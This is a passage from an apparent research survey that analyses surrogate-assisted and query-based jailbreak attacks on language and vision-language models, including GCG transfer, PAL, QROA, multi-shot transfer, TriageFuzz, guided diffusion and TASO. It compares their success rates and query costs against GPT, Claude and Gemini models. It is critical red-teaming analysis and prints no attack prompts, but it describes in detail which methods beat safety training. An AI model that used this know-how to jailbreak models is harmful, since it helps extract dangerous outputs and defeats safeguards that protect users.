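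The last two rows do show the effect of similarity. When the surrogate is the target itself, the attacker has a perfect gradient. Replacing it with the gradient of a larger model from the same family halves the number of successes, and with 574 strings, chance can't explain the 40-point gap. Being from the same family doesn't reliably make a model a good surrogate. The 13B model's gradient worked almost as well against Vicuna 33B as the target's own gradient, while the 7B model was a poor surrogate for both larger models.

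Pure transfer can also fail when the attack doesn't demand an exact string. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, used GCG for ordinary jailbreaks and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B did not work reliably on Llama-2-13B, or vice versa. Those made on the 13B model raised even that model's share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. A transfer attack can therefore fail because the search on the surrogate went badly.

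### An unaligned surrogate for GPT-3.5

The closed target was GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Hayase and colleagues chose the original Mistral 7B as the surrogate. It is a *base model*, trained to predict text but not to refuse harmful requests. They consider it unsuitable for a pure transfer attack because a prompt that works on a model without safety training may not overcome another model's refusals.

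At each step, Mistral scored 8,192 candidates and the attacker submitted the best 32, or one in 256, compared with one in four for PAL's filter. The budget was $1 per string. Hayase and colleagues say the open-model tests allowed nearly 400 times as many queries, which implies roughly 650 queries per string here.

The attack produced 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. The 574 attempts cost $80 in total. String length explained most of the failures. The attack succeeded on 97.9% of strings no longer than the 20-token prompt. It also succeeded on all 39 of the longer failed strings that the researchers retried with double the prompt length and budget. The model's output varied slightly from one call to the next, but about 90% of the successful prompts worked again on a second try.

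Much of this success depended on the starting prompt, which the attacker designs to make the wanted string likely. It produced 161 of the strings, or 28%, before any search. The search then solved about 333 of the remaining 413, bringing the total to 86.0%. But when Hayase and colleagues started from random tokens, the attack succeeded on only 2 of the 20 strings they tried. With so few strings, the true rate could be from about 1% to 32%, so the attack from random tokens may have been no worse than the starting prompt without any search.

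The choice of Mistral suggests that ranking requires much less of a surrogate than transfer does. As a filter, Mistral only had to place some useful changes among its top 32. The changes that make a given string more likely probably depend largely on general patterns of language, many of which Mistral would have learned without any safety training. A base model may also be a better surrogate for a target that simply continues text than for a chatbot.

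The evidence for this is indirect, however. The paper doesn't report how well Mistral's ranking matched the target's, and no run replaced Mistral's choices with random ones. The starting prompt and 32 random changes per step might have achieved some of the 86.0% on their own.

### The version without a surrogate

Hayase and colleagues also built a query-only attack, using a more efficient version of GCG's search. GCG spreads its trial changes over every position in the suffix. The new version first tries one change at each position, then makes the remaining trials at the position where the loss fell most.

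The researchers tested GCQ on Vicuna 7B with and without the target's own gradient. With the gradient, GCQ needed about half as many queries as the original GCG to reach the same success rate. With random tokens instead, it still beat the original GCG, which had the gradient, by about 30%.

These figures suggest that a perfect gradient within the same search saves roughly 29% to 35% of the queries, depending on whether "30%" means 30% fewer queries or 30% more progress per query. A surrogate's gradient would presumably save less. This limit does not apply to ranking candidates by loss, which can be far more informative. A surrogate identical to the target could pick the best of 8,192 candidates without any queries.

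The test also raises a doubt about the 38.8% success rate with the 13B surrogate. If the original GCG's success rate on Vicuna 7B was near the 79.1% in the table, the query-only version should have reached a similar level within the same budget. An attacker without a surrogate might then have done twice as well. This could happen because GCG tries only the tokens on its shortlists, and a poorly matched gradient may leave out the useful ones. But the two attacks used different searches, and nobody ran the improved search with the 13B surrogate.

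Nobody has compared the hybrid and query-only versions on a closed language model. Given enough queries, the query-only version evaded content classifiers from OpenAI and Meta in nearly all cases, but that test did not include the hybrid version. Both versions need score access, which OpenAI restricted soon afterwards.

### How well a much smaller model ranks candidates

A separate experiment measured the agreement between surrogate and target that GCQ assumes. It comes from *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Probe Sampling, the GCG filter that *Claudini* later tested. In the main tests, the filter was GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and no safety training. The target, Llama-2-7B, is more than 50 times larger.

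In each GCG step, GPT-2 scores all 512 candidates, and the target scores 32 chosen at random. The attacker compares the two models' rankings of those 32. The more closely the rankings agree, the fewer of GPT-2's top-ranked candidates the target has to score. On average, the target scored about 35 of these in addition to the random 32, for a total of 67 evaluations per step instead of 512.

The average rank correlation was 0.45, but this is harder to interpret because the paper and its published code use different formulas. Under the formula printed in the paper, two unrelated rankings would average 0.5. The code uses the standard coefficient, under which unrelated rankings average 0 and 0.45 is moderate agreement. The reported figures presumably come from the code.

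Probe Sampling raised the success rate on 100 harmful requests from 69% to 81% and made each step 3.5 times faster. The higher success rate probably didn't come from the filter. In another test, Zhao and colleagues had the target score all 512 candidates, which makes the procedure identical to GCG. This version succeeded on 87% of requests, compared with 66% for the GCG baseline on the same set, so chance or some difference in the code must account for much of the gap. The computational saving looks more reliable, since the attack with the filter still succeeded on 85% of requests when the target scored only about an eighth as many candidates.

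Zhao and colleagues then tried seven small models as the filter.

| Surrogate | Parameters | Rank agreement with Llama-2-7B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.45 | 85% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 0.51 | 81% |
| Flan-T5 | 248 million | 0.61 | 57% |
| BART | 406 million | 0.46 | 76% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 0.52 | 72% |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 0.52 | 82% |
| Sheared-LLaMA | 1.3 billion | 0.35 | 91% |

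Sheared-LLaMA did best, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its being a cut-down copy of Llama 2. But TinyLlama, which shares Llama 2's architecture and vocabulary, did worse than GPT-2. With 100 requests per model, gaps of up to about 11 points could also be due to chance.

Rank agreement predicted success poorly. Flan-T5 agreed most with the target but gave the lowest success rate, while Sheared-LLaMA agreed least and gave the highest. High agreement makes the attacker test fewer candidates, but this is only part of the explanation, because GPT-2 still reached 77% when the researchers fixed its filter at about the same size as Flan-T5's. Agreement is averaged over 32 random candidates, so it may be a poor measure of whether a surrogate can find the few best ones, which the attack needs. PAL's runs without retraining suggested the same problem.

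### Similarity across 20 models

The broadest study of similarity concerns finished jailbreak prompts rather than token changes. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and compared every pair of models.

To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each one, the 100 others whose internal representations in a given model were closest to its own. Two models are similar if they produce many of the same neighbours. The researchers then calculated how often a prompt that works on one model had scored higher on the other model than a prompt that fails on the first. A surrogate needs to rank prompts this way to serve as a filter.

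Every pair of very similar models predicted each other's failures well, but so did some dissimilar pairs. Similarity was therefore enough for a good ranking but not necessary. An attacker can't dismiss a surrogate just because it differs from the target, which is consistent with the choice of Mistral as the surrogate for GPT-3.5. The relationship between similarity and ranking quality was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

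An attacker can also make a surrogate more similar to the target. Angell and colleagues trained three open models on other models' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14, from 0.28 to 0.42 in the largest case, and prompts that were strong on the retrained surrogate worked better on the target. GCG suffixes made on the retrained models also transferred better. Retraining the surrogate had not consistently raised PAL's success rate, but PAL used a narrow set of near-identical attack prompts, whereas these instructions were varied. The 52,000 queries are about twice PAL's query budget for one request, but the attacker makes them once and none looks suspicious. The study didn't test a hybrid attack, so it doesn't show how many later queries such a surrogate would save.

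A surrogate can have a different architecture from the target. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in a text in any order instead of writing it from left to right. Given a harmful answer, it can generate prompts likely to precede that answer. If each prompt has a probability p of working on the target, at least one of N works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 2%, at least one of a hundred prompts would work 87% of the time. On this account, the surrogate's internal design doesn't matter as long as some of its prompts are ones the target is vulnerable to. The attack succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama 3 8B and on 88% to 100% for three versions with extra protection. The target's answers never change the prompts, so this is a transfer attack with several tries.

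### QROA: a predictor trained on the target's answers

A surrogate that only has to rank candidates may not need to be a language model. In *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024) used a small neural network as the surrogate. It takes a suffix and predicts how harmful the target's answer will be, and the attacker trains it on the target's answers during the attack. QROA works with text-only access. Hayase and colleagues had left this setting for future work, and *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) later tackled it without a surrogate.

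At each step, the attacker makes 10,000 random variations of a promising suffix, and the predictor picks 100 to submit. A separate classifier scores the harmfulness of each answer, and the attacker retrains the predictor on a sample of the scores so far. The attacker then chooses the next suffix to vary, favouring suffixes with high average scores but giving a bonus to those with few tests, so that one lucky answer doesn't dominate the search.

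The predictor has about 70,000 trainable parameters, roughly 100,000 times fewer than a 7-billion-parameter surrogate. Its first layer is the token embedding table from GPT-2, an open language model. The table places related tokens near each other, so a result for one token also informs the predictions for similar ones. GPT-2 has been public since 2019, so attackers would still have this table if newer open models were restricted.

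Jawad and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests per model. They counted a request as a success if the best suffix worked in at least 20% of repeated trials, so a "successful" suffix may fail most of the time.

| Query budget | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 42% | 16% | 66% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 62% | 18% | 80% | 32% |
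| 25,000 | 78% | 74% | 24% | 90% | 42% |
| 30,000 | 84% | 74% | 24% | 92% | 44% |

On Llama-2-7B, QROA's 24% at 25,000 queries is close to the 26% that RAL achieved without a surrogate and half of PAL's 48%, though the judges and definitions of success differ. Jawad and colleagues also report 82% on the same model for an extended version, QROA+, but that result relied on open weights in two ways. QROA+ started from ten suffixes that GCG, which needs a model's gradients, had produced for other requests, and its predictor used embeddings from Vicuna instead of GPT-2.

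Reusing old suffixes also helped on a closed model, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, where it raised QROA's success rate from 42% to 56% and lowered the average number of queries from 1,518 to 431. As in the image experiments, information from earlier attacks provided some of the benefit that a surrogate might otherwise provide.

The predictor's contribution remains unknown, because the main experiments include no run in which the attacker picks the 100 suffixes at random. Related methods had already learned from the target alone. *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (2021) trained surrogates for image classifiers from scratch on the target's answers, and *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) applied Bayesian optimisation to prompts. A predictor of this kind starts with almost no information about the target and needs thousands of answers to improve. A downloaded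 language model can rank candidates before the first query, so any advantage it has over a learned predictor should be largest when the attacker can make few queries.

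## Closed text models: prompts developed on surrogates, then tried on the target

PAL and GCQ both need the target's scores, which many closed models don't return. An attacker who gets only text can still search on surrogates, whose scores are always available. In a *transfer-seeded search*, the attacker runs a jailbreak search against one or more surrogates, keeps the prompts it produces along the way, and tries them all on the target. An ordinary transfer attack submits only the prompt that did best on the surrogate, which may not be the one that works best on the target.

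A transfer-seeded search is a transfer attack with many tries, however many queries it uses, because the attacker learns from the target only which of the finished prompts worked. In a true hybrid, the target's answers change what the attacker writes next.

### 240 prompts for each request

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested this approach on closed models from 2024. In each round, an attacker model (Mixtral) writes 16 prompts for a harmful request, and the search ranks them by their loss on the surrogates. A feedback model then describes in words how the better prompts differ from the worse ones. This description acts as a gradient, indicating the direction of improvement, and shapes the instructions for the next round.

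After 15 rounds the attacker has 240 prompts and submits all of them. Sabbaghi and colleagues call this *multi-shot transfer*, as opposed to submitting one prompt (*one-shot transfer*). The search also scores many trial prompts that never reach the target. It calculates about 1,900 losses per request, which takes only computing time on a surrogate but would take many queries on a closed model.

The three surrogates were Llama-2-7B and two models with extra training to resist jailbreaks, Llama-3-8B-RR and R2D2. The researchers ran the search on each surrogate's loss separately and on the average of all three.

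They took 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used its classifier to judge the replies. Three experts then checked every reply the classifier had marked as a success, without knowing which attack had produced it. A reply counted only if all three agreed. The table shows the success rates, with the lowest and highest of the three results for single surrogates.

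| Target | PAIR | TAP-T | One-shot, single surrogate | Multi-shot, single surrogate | Multi-shot, combined surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 28% | 2–4% | 10–18% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 50% | 12–18% | 54–66% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 88% | 28–42% | 78–94% | 86% |
| o1-preview | 16% | 20% | 10–14% | 6–30% | 56% |

PAIR and TAP make about 90 queries per request in their standard forms, compared with 240 for multi-shot transfer. Gemini and o1-preview blocked some prompts at random, so the researchers repeated a blocked query three times before accepting the refusal.

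The combined surrogates clearly beat TAP-T only on o1-preview, where they led by 36 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 18. Their leads of 8 points on Claude and 14 on Gemini were within the margin of error, and TAP-T succeeded on one more request than they did on GPT-4o. The combined surrogates clearly beat PAIR on o1-preview and GPT-4o.

The 94% that Sabbaghi and colleagues report for GPT-4o in the text of their paper comes from a single surrogate, Llama-2-7B. An attacker couldn't have known beforehand that this surrogate would do best on GPT-4o. It did worst on o1-preview, with 6%.

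### What the extra queries added

One-shot and multi-shot transfer use the same search and the same surrogate, so the gap between their success rates measures the benefit of trying the whole collection. Trying them all raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 34% to 94% with Llama-2-7B as the surrogate, and on Gemini from 12% to 66% with R2D2. The collection evidently contained many working prompts that did not have the lowest loss on the surrogate. PAL's surrogate was also an unreliable guide to the best candidates.

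More tries helped much less on the two more resistant models. If each of 240 prompts had an independent 10% chance of working on o1-preview, at least one would almost always succeed. But with single surrogates, only 6% to 30% of requests produced a success. The prompts for a given request therefore tend to fail together, and submitting more similar prompts adds little. In an extreme case, the combined surrogates succeeded on one of 50 requests to Cygnet, a model with a strict safety filter.

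The o1-preview figures are noisy. With Llama-2-7B, multi-shot transfer succeeded on 6% of requests and one-shot transfer on 10%, even though submitting more prompts can't reduce the chance of a success. The difference is two requests, and o1-preview's replies varied from one call to the next.

The additional queries also affect how many queries each success takes. If PAIR kept its standard limit of 90 queries and repeats of blocked prompts don't count, the combined surrogates would need at most about 430 queries per success on o1-preview, including those spent on failed attempts, while PAIR would need at least 470. On Claude, the surrogates would need at least 430 and PAIR at most 450. So the surrogates probably saved queries on o1-preview, but there is no sign that they did on Claude.

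### Why the surrogate's share is unknown

Multi-shot transfer differs from PAIR in its search procedure and number of queries as well as its use of surrogates. The comparison with TAP-T may be even less direct, because the T normally stands for transfer, meaning that the prompts come from a TAP run on another model. If that is true here, PAIR is the only query-only attack in the table.

To isolate the surrogate's effect, an experimenter would keep the attacker model, the 15 rounds and the 240 queries, but order the prompts at random instead of by their losses. Nobody ran this version on the closed models. In a search that used the target's own loss, Sabbaghi and colleagues shuffled and reversed the order of the prompts before passing them to the feedback model. Reversing the order lowered the success rate, so the order carries useful information when it is based on the target's loss.

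Comparing the surrogates gives better evidence about the closed models, because the search and the number of prompts stay the same. If the surrogates' losses had no bearing on o1-preview, all four versions should have done about equally well. Their success rates were 6%, 24%, 30% and 56%, which is far more variation than chance would normally produce. The choice of loss clearly affected the attack, but this doesn't show how well a search without any surrogate would do, since a bad surrogate might be worse than none.

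The two surrogates with extra training against jailbreaks did better than Llama-2-7B on o1-preview and slightly better on Claude, but not on GPT-4o. Robust surrogates also worked best against robust targets in the image experiments, but three surrogates are too few to tell whether this holds for language models.

Other tests suggest that PAIR's smaller budget doesn't explain its lower success rates. When Sabbaghi and colleagues ran PAIR on Llama-2-7B for 15 rounds instead of the standard three, it gained only two more successes. After several refusals, PAIR tended to drift from the original request. But using the larger budget for more independent attempts, rather than more rounds, might have worked better.

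A more capable attacker model didn't help PAIR either. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writing the prompts, PAIR succeeded on 16% of requests to both Claude and o1-preview, almost the same as with Mixtral. Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking stronger models requires feedback based on the loss. Their evidence is too limited to show this, since they tried only one strong attacker model in one search procedure, and a different procedure might make better use of the model.

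The loss seems to help most when the attacker model is weak. On Llama-3-8B, the search using the target's own loss succeeded on 64% of requests with Vicuna as the attacker model and 88% with Mixtral. PAIR succeeded on 20% and 66%, respectively, so the gap shrank from 44 points to 22. If this trend continues, surrogates will add less as attacker models improve, but the DeepSeek-R1 result doesn't show such a decline.

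The search also beat TAP-T on five open models, again using the target's own loss, by an average of 13 points and at most 30. The 36-point lead on o1-preview looks unusual because the search used a surrogate's loss there, which should normally be a poorer guide than the target's own. That lead comes from one run on 50 requests, which isn't enough to tell whether it would happen again.

### A surrogate that locates the cause of a refusal

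TriageFuzz, the attack in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, uses a surrogate (Llama-3.1-8B) throughout the search and needs far fewer queries. The surrogate's internal activity indicates which parts of a prompt contribute most to a refusal, and an attacker model (Vicuna-13B) rewrites those parts. The surrogate also gives each new prompt a refusal score, and the attacker model produces more variations of those with low scores.

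TriageFuzz submits prompts to the target in every round, as a hybrid would, but in the published algorithm the target's reply determines only whether the search stops. A refusal doesn't change the scores or influence the next prompts, so the attacker could write all the prompts in advance and submit them in the same order with the same result.

The test on closed models compared TriageFuzz with three query-only attacks: PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz, which modifies existing jailbreak templates. The table gives success rates after 10 and 25 queries per request.

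| Target | PAIR | TAP | GPTFuzz | TriageFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.5%, 74.0% | 40.5%, 58.0% | 32.5%, 52.0% | 68.0%, 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5%, 61.5% | 32.0%, 52.0% | 3.0%, 5.0% | 50.0%, 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.5%, 28.0% | 3.5%, 24.5% | 0.0%, 3.0% | 47.5%, 80.5% |

On Claude, TriageFuzz's success rate after 25 queries is more than 50 percentage points higher than PAIR's. The success rates are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test set of 200 requests. With that many requests, chance could explain a gap of only about 10 points. The 25-query budget stops attacks designed for about 90 queries early, but it also reflects what a rate-limited attacker could do.

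The scoring is less strict than in the tests by Sabbaghi and colleagues. A safety classifier, MD-Judge, judged whether each reply broke safety rules, and no person checked its decisions. An attack that rewrites the most sensitive parts of a request may get a reply that is harmful but no longer answers the original question. If the classifier counts such replies as successes, the scoring favours attacks that change the request more.

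In one experiment, the attacker rewrote randomly chosen parts of prompts instead of the parts that the surrogate identified. This version did worse at every budget from 10 to 25 queries on three open-weight target models. The surrogate's refusal scores presumably still determined which prompts the attacker developed, so the surrogate's full benefit could be larger than this experiment shows, but nobody measured it on a closed model.

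Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2-7B or Mistral-7B as the surrogate typically changed the success rate by only 2 to 4 points. TriageFuzz presents this as evidence that language models share patterns of refusal. The same result would occur if none of the surrogates contributed much, so the test supports this explanation only when combined with the random-rewriting experiment.

They also measured directly how closely the models agreed. For each of several open models, they trained a small classifier to calculate a refusal score from the model's internal activity, then ranked a mix of harmful and harmless prompts by this score. The rank correlation between two models was often close to 0.90.

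Much of this agreement may come from mixing harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose half the prompts are harmful and every model ranks all of them above the harmless ones. The correlation would then be 0.75 even if the models' rankings within each half were unrelated. Under the same assumptions, an overall correlation of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 within each half. That is still useful, but the attack has to rank variations of a single harmful request, which are more alike than the prompts in this test.

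### Guidance from a diffusion model

A third attack does all its searching before it first queries the target. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) uses the open diffusion language model LLaDA both to write the prompts and as the surrogate. The attack first identifies neurons in LLaDA that are more active for harmful requests than for harmless ones. As LLaDA fills in a prompt, the attack favours words that keep these neurons' activity low. It produces 20 prompts per request, ranks them using LLaDA's neuron activity and replies, and submits only the best five to the target.

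The attack counts as successful if any of the five works, and the target's answers are used only to determine this. The table shows success rates on newer models for two sets of requests, the first with 1,000 and the second with 100. An automatic judge, Qwen3Guard, scored the replies.

| Target | JailBreakV-28K | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 71% |
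| GPT-5.4 Nano | 70% | 57% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 52% | 32% |

These are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on the strongest closed models. The success rate also depends on the requests, and on Claude 4.5 Haiku it differs by 20 points between the two collections.

Dumitrescu and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the guidance by comparing the full attack, on 100 requests, with a version in which LLaDA wrote the prompts without any attempt to keep the neurons' activation low. They also tested LLaDA on the original requests, before the attack reworded them in milder language.

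| Target | Original request, no guidance | Reworded request, no guidance | Reworded request, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23% | 53% | 84% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 43% | 86% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50% | 88% | 96% |

On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the guidance added 31 points, with a margin of error of about 12. If both versions selected their five prompts in the same way, the whole gain comes from the surrogate's internal activity, which an attacker can read only in an open model. This is stronger evidence for an effect on a closed target than any comparison with PAIR or TAP. But it applies to an attacker who makes five queries and learns nothing from refusals, and one who used the target's answers better might have achieved some of the same gain without the guidance.

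The version without guidance also depends on open weights, since LLaDA writes its prompts. A copy of LLaDA with some of its safety-related neurons switched off rewords the requests, and this rewording alone added 30 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A closed attacker model might also have reworded the requests, if it did not refuse.

The comparison with query-only attacks is weaker because Dumitrescu and colleagues took the results for PAIR, TAP and Puzzler from an earlier paper on an attack called NeuroStrike, although they sampled their own requests the same way that paper did. Puzzler disguises a request as a set of indirect clues and adapts them to the target's answers.

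| Target | PAIR | TAP | Puzzler | NeuroStrike | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 14% | 73% | 55% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 10% | 8% | 86% | 49% | 86% |

The surrogate-based attack appears far stronger than PAIR and TAP, but its lead over Puzzler is 10 points on one model and almost nothing on the other. NeuroStrike, which uses a surrogate to train a model that writes jailbreak prompts, did worse than Puzzler on both. A researcher who had included only PAIR and TAP would have greatly overestimated the value of surrogates, as would one who had left Square out of the comparison for image attacks.

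### A query-only attack that learns from refusals

Attackers can also make better use of the target's answers without a surrogate. *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two searches. A random search changes the tokens at the end of the prompt to make a compliant opening more likely, using the probabilities that OpenAI's interface returns. If the target still refuses or gives a poor answer, an attacker model describes what went wrong and adds instructions to the main part of the prompt.

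TASO succeeded on 92% of 50 HarmBench requests to the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, with an average of 222 queries. PAL had reached 70% to 74% on that version, with thousands of queries per success. The requests and judges differ, so the success rates aren't directly comparable, but PAL used more than ten times as many queries. TASO also succeeded on 8 of 10 requests to GPT-4 Turbo, with an average of 205 queries. Like PAL, it needs score access.

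To test how much the added instructions contribute, Wang and colleagues kept the main part of the prompt fixed and ran only the token search. They ran these tests on open models, where they could compute the target's gradient.

| Target | Fixed instructions | Instructions revised after failures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 70% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10% | 88% |
| Llama-3-70B | 74% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 88% |

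On Llama-3-8B, revising the instructions in response to failures raised the success rate by 78 points and cut the average number of queries from about 47,800 to 5,400. On Llama-3.1-70B, the version with fixed instructions did better, though it needed nearly twice as many queries.

A hybrid attack could apply the same idea to prompts from a surrogate by using the target's refusals to revise them. Multi-shot transfer, TriageFuzz and guided diffusion do not use this information.

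## Closed vision-language models: queries alone, transfer alone and both together

Text experiments on closed models rarely compare the same search with and without a surrogate. Researchers have made that comparison on closed *vision-language models*, which answer questions about pictures. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025), Zhang, Ding and colleagues tried to make five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic misread photographs, using queries alone, transfer alone and both together. Misreadings are easier to score than harmful help, but the results may not predict how well these methods elicit harmful help.

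### Asking the target to compare two images

The query search is based on the Square attack, which normally uses scores to decide whether to keep each random change to the image. With text-only access, the attacker needs another way to tell whether a change helped.

Asking the target to state its confidence as a number didn't work. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model whose true scores they could read. Its stated confidence was nearly always 0, 5 or 95 out of 100, which was too coarse to show the small improvements that a search depends on.

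Comparisons worked better. The attacker shows the target two versions of the photograph, one with the latest change and one without, and asks which is closer to the attacker's goal. If the target picks the changed version, the search continues from there. Otherwise the attacker discards the change and tries another. Qwen's choices followed its true scores fairly well. It sometimes accepted a change that made the image worse, but only when the two versions were nearly tied. It more often rejected a useful change, which slows the search but doesn't misdirect it. As in the label-only image attacks, each answer indicates whether a change helped, but not by how much.

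The target must be able to make the comparison. Qwen2.5-VL-3B always picked the first image, even when the researchers swapped the two. Within the Qwen family, attacks using queries alone succeeded 5% of the time on the 3B model, 21% on the 7B and 47% on the 72B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to this kind of attack. Their Claude results don't fit that pattern, since queries alone succeeded more often on the small Claude Haiku 3.5 than on Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Opus 4.

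### Three attacks on the same 57 photographs

The test used 57 ImageNet photographs that every target had recognised correctly. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 32 out of 255 and make up to 1,000 queries per photograph. An attack succeeded if the target then answered that the photograph did not contain the object.

For the transfer attack, the researchers altered each photograph using three open CLIP models of different sizes as surrogates. The hybrid attack started its query search from that altered photograph and did not use the surrogates again, whereas P-RGF uses the surrogate's gradient throughout the search.

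The last two columns give the hybrid's lead in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published rates.

| Target | Queries alone | Transfer alone | Both | Lead over queries alone | Lead over transfer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 44 ± 14 | 2 ± 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% | 46 ± 15 | 9 ± 16 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% | 14 ± 11 | 25 ± 18 |
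| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% | 42 ± 15 | 7 ± 18 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% | 39 ± 14 | 33 ± 17 |

The hybrid's lead over the query-only attack measures the benefit of the surrogate, because both attacks used the same search, budget, photographs and test of success. The lead is positive on all five models and at least 39 points on four of them. These margins account for the overlap between the two attacks, which Zhang and colleagues report indirectly by giving the share of photographs that at least one attack solved. On Claude Opus 4, the hybrid solved 23 photographs that the query-only attack missed, and the reverse happened once. The evidence is weakest on Claude Haiku 3.5, where the split was 10 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

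The hybrid attack's lead over transfer alone shows what the queries added, and it is clear only on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5. The margins of error in this column are calculated as if the two attacks had used separate photographs, because the overlap isn't published. They are probably too wide, since the hybrid should keep every success of the transfer attack.

These results also depend on the strength of the query-only attack. Zhang and colleagues did little tuning and suggest that asking each question several times and taking a majority vote might help. A better query-only attack could reduce the benefit of using a surrogate, as Square did in a comparison with P-RGF.

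### Why queries added more on Claude Opus 4

Queries can add successes only on photographs where transfer failed. If the hybrid attack kept all the transfer attack's successes, the published success rates show how many photographs remained and on how many of those the search succeeded.

| Target | Failed transfers | Solved by the search | Share solved | Queries alone, all 57 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
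| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 1 | 25% | 51% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 | 5 | 31% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 37 | 14 | 38% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 29 | 4 | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 | 19 | 49% | 26% |

Queries added little to transfer on GPT-4o mini, because transfer failed on only four photographs. Transfer failed on 29 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but queries added little there too, because it was the hardest closed model to attack with them. On Claude Opus 4, transfer failed on many photographs, and the query search then succeeded on about half of those.

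Claude Opus 4 is also the only model where the results show that failed transfers were better starting points than the original photographs. Queries alone solved 15 photographs and transfer alone solved 18, so running the two attacks separately would have solved at most 33, while the hybrid solved 37. The difference is small, and another run of this random search might reduce it. On the other four models, most or all of the surrogate benefit may have come from direct transfers. But the failed transfers probably included the harder photographs, so these shares may understate how much the better starting point helped.

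The search sometimes succeeded from the original image but failed from the one altered by the transfer attack. This happened with one or two photographs on each closed model, eight cases out of 285 in all. Some of these may be due to chance, because a second random search from the same starting point could also solve a few photographs that the first did not. An attacker could search from both images and keep whichever result worked, but this would use up to twice as many queries.

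Zhang and colleagues also tried targeted attacks, which aim to make the model report a particular wrong object. Queries helped most on GPT-5 mini, with an improvement from 70.1% to 79.0%, a difference of about five photographs. Without score access, the targeted search did not work at all on the open Qwen and Llama models, which couldn't make the more complicated comparison.

### The benefit shrinks when the target returns scores

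The researchers repeated the untargeted test on the six models that allowed score access. The table gives success rates without and with the transfer start.

| Target | Text-only access | Score access |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% to 66.6% | 93.0% to 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% to 71.9% | 96.5% to 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% to 77.2% | 82.5% to 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% to 94.7% | 87.7% to 98.2% |
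| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% to 71.9% | 45.6% to 84.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% to 70.2% | 10.5% to 80.7% |

On GPT-4o mini, the surrogate added 44 points with text-only access and about 11 with scores. Its benefit also shrank sharply with scores on the three Qwen models, because the score-based search already succeeded on most photographs. This agrees with the theory for label-only attacks, in which a surrogate replaces more queries when each answer carries less information.

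The larger Llama model is an exception. Its scores made the query-only search worse, and the benefit of using a surrogate grew to 70 points. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this result, but the search probably used the scores badly.

### Do GPT models share an image encoder with CLIP?

A vision-language model contains an *image encoder*, which turns a picture into numbers that the language model takes as input. Zhang and colleagues suggest that transfer worked so well on the GPT models because OpenAI uses an encoder very similar to the open CLIP models. This would explain the pattern in their results, but OpenAI hasn't published its encoders, and a high transfer rate is weak evidence of which encoders it uses.

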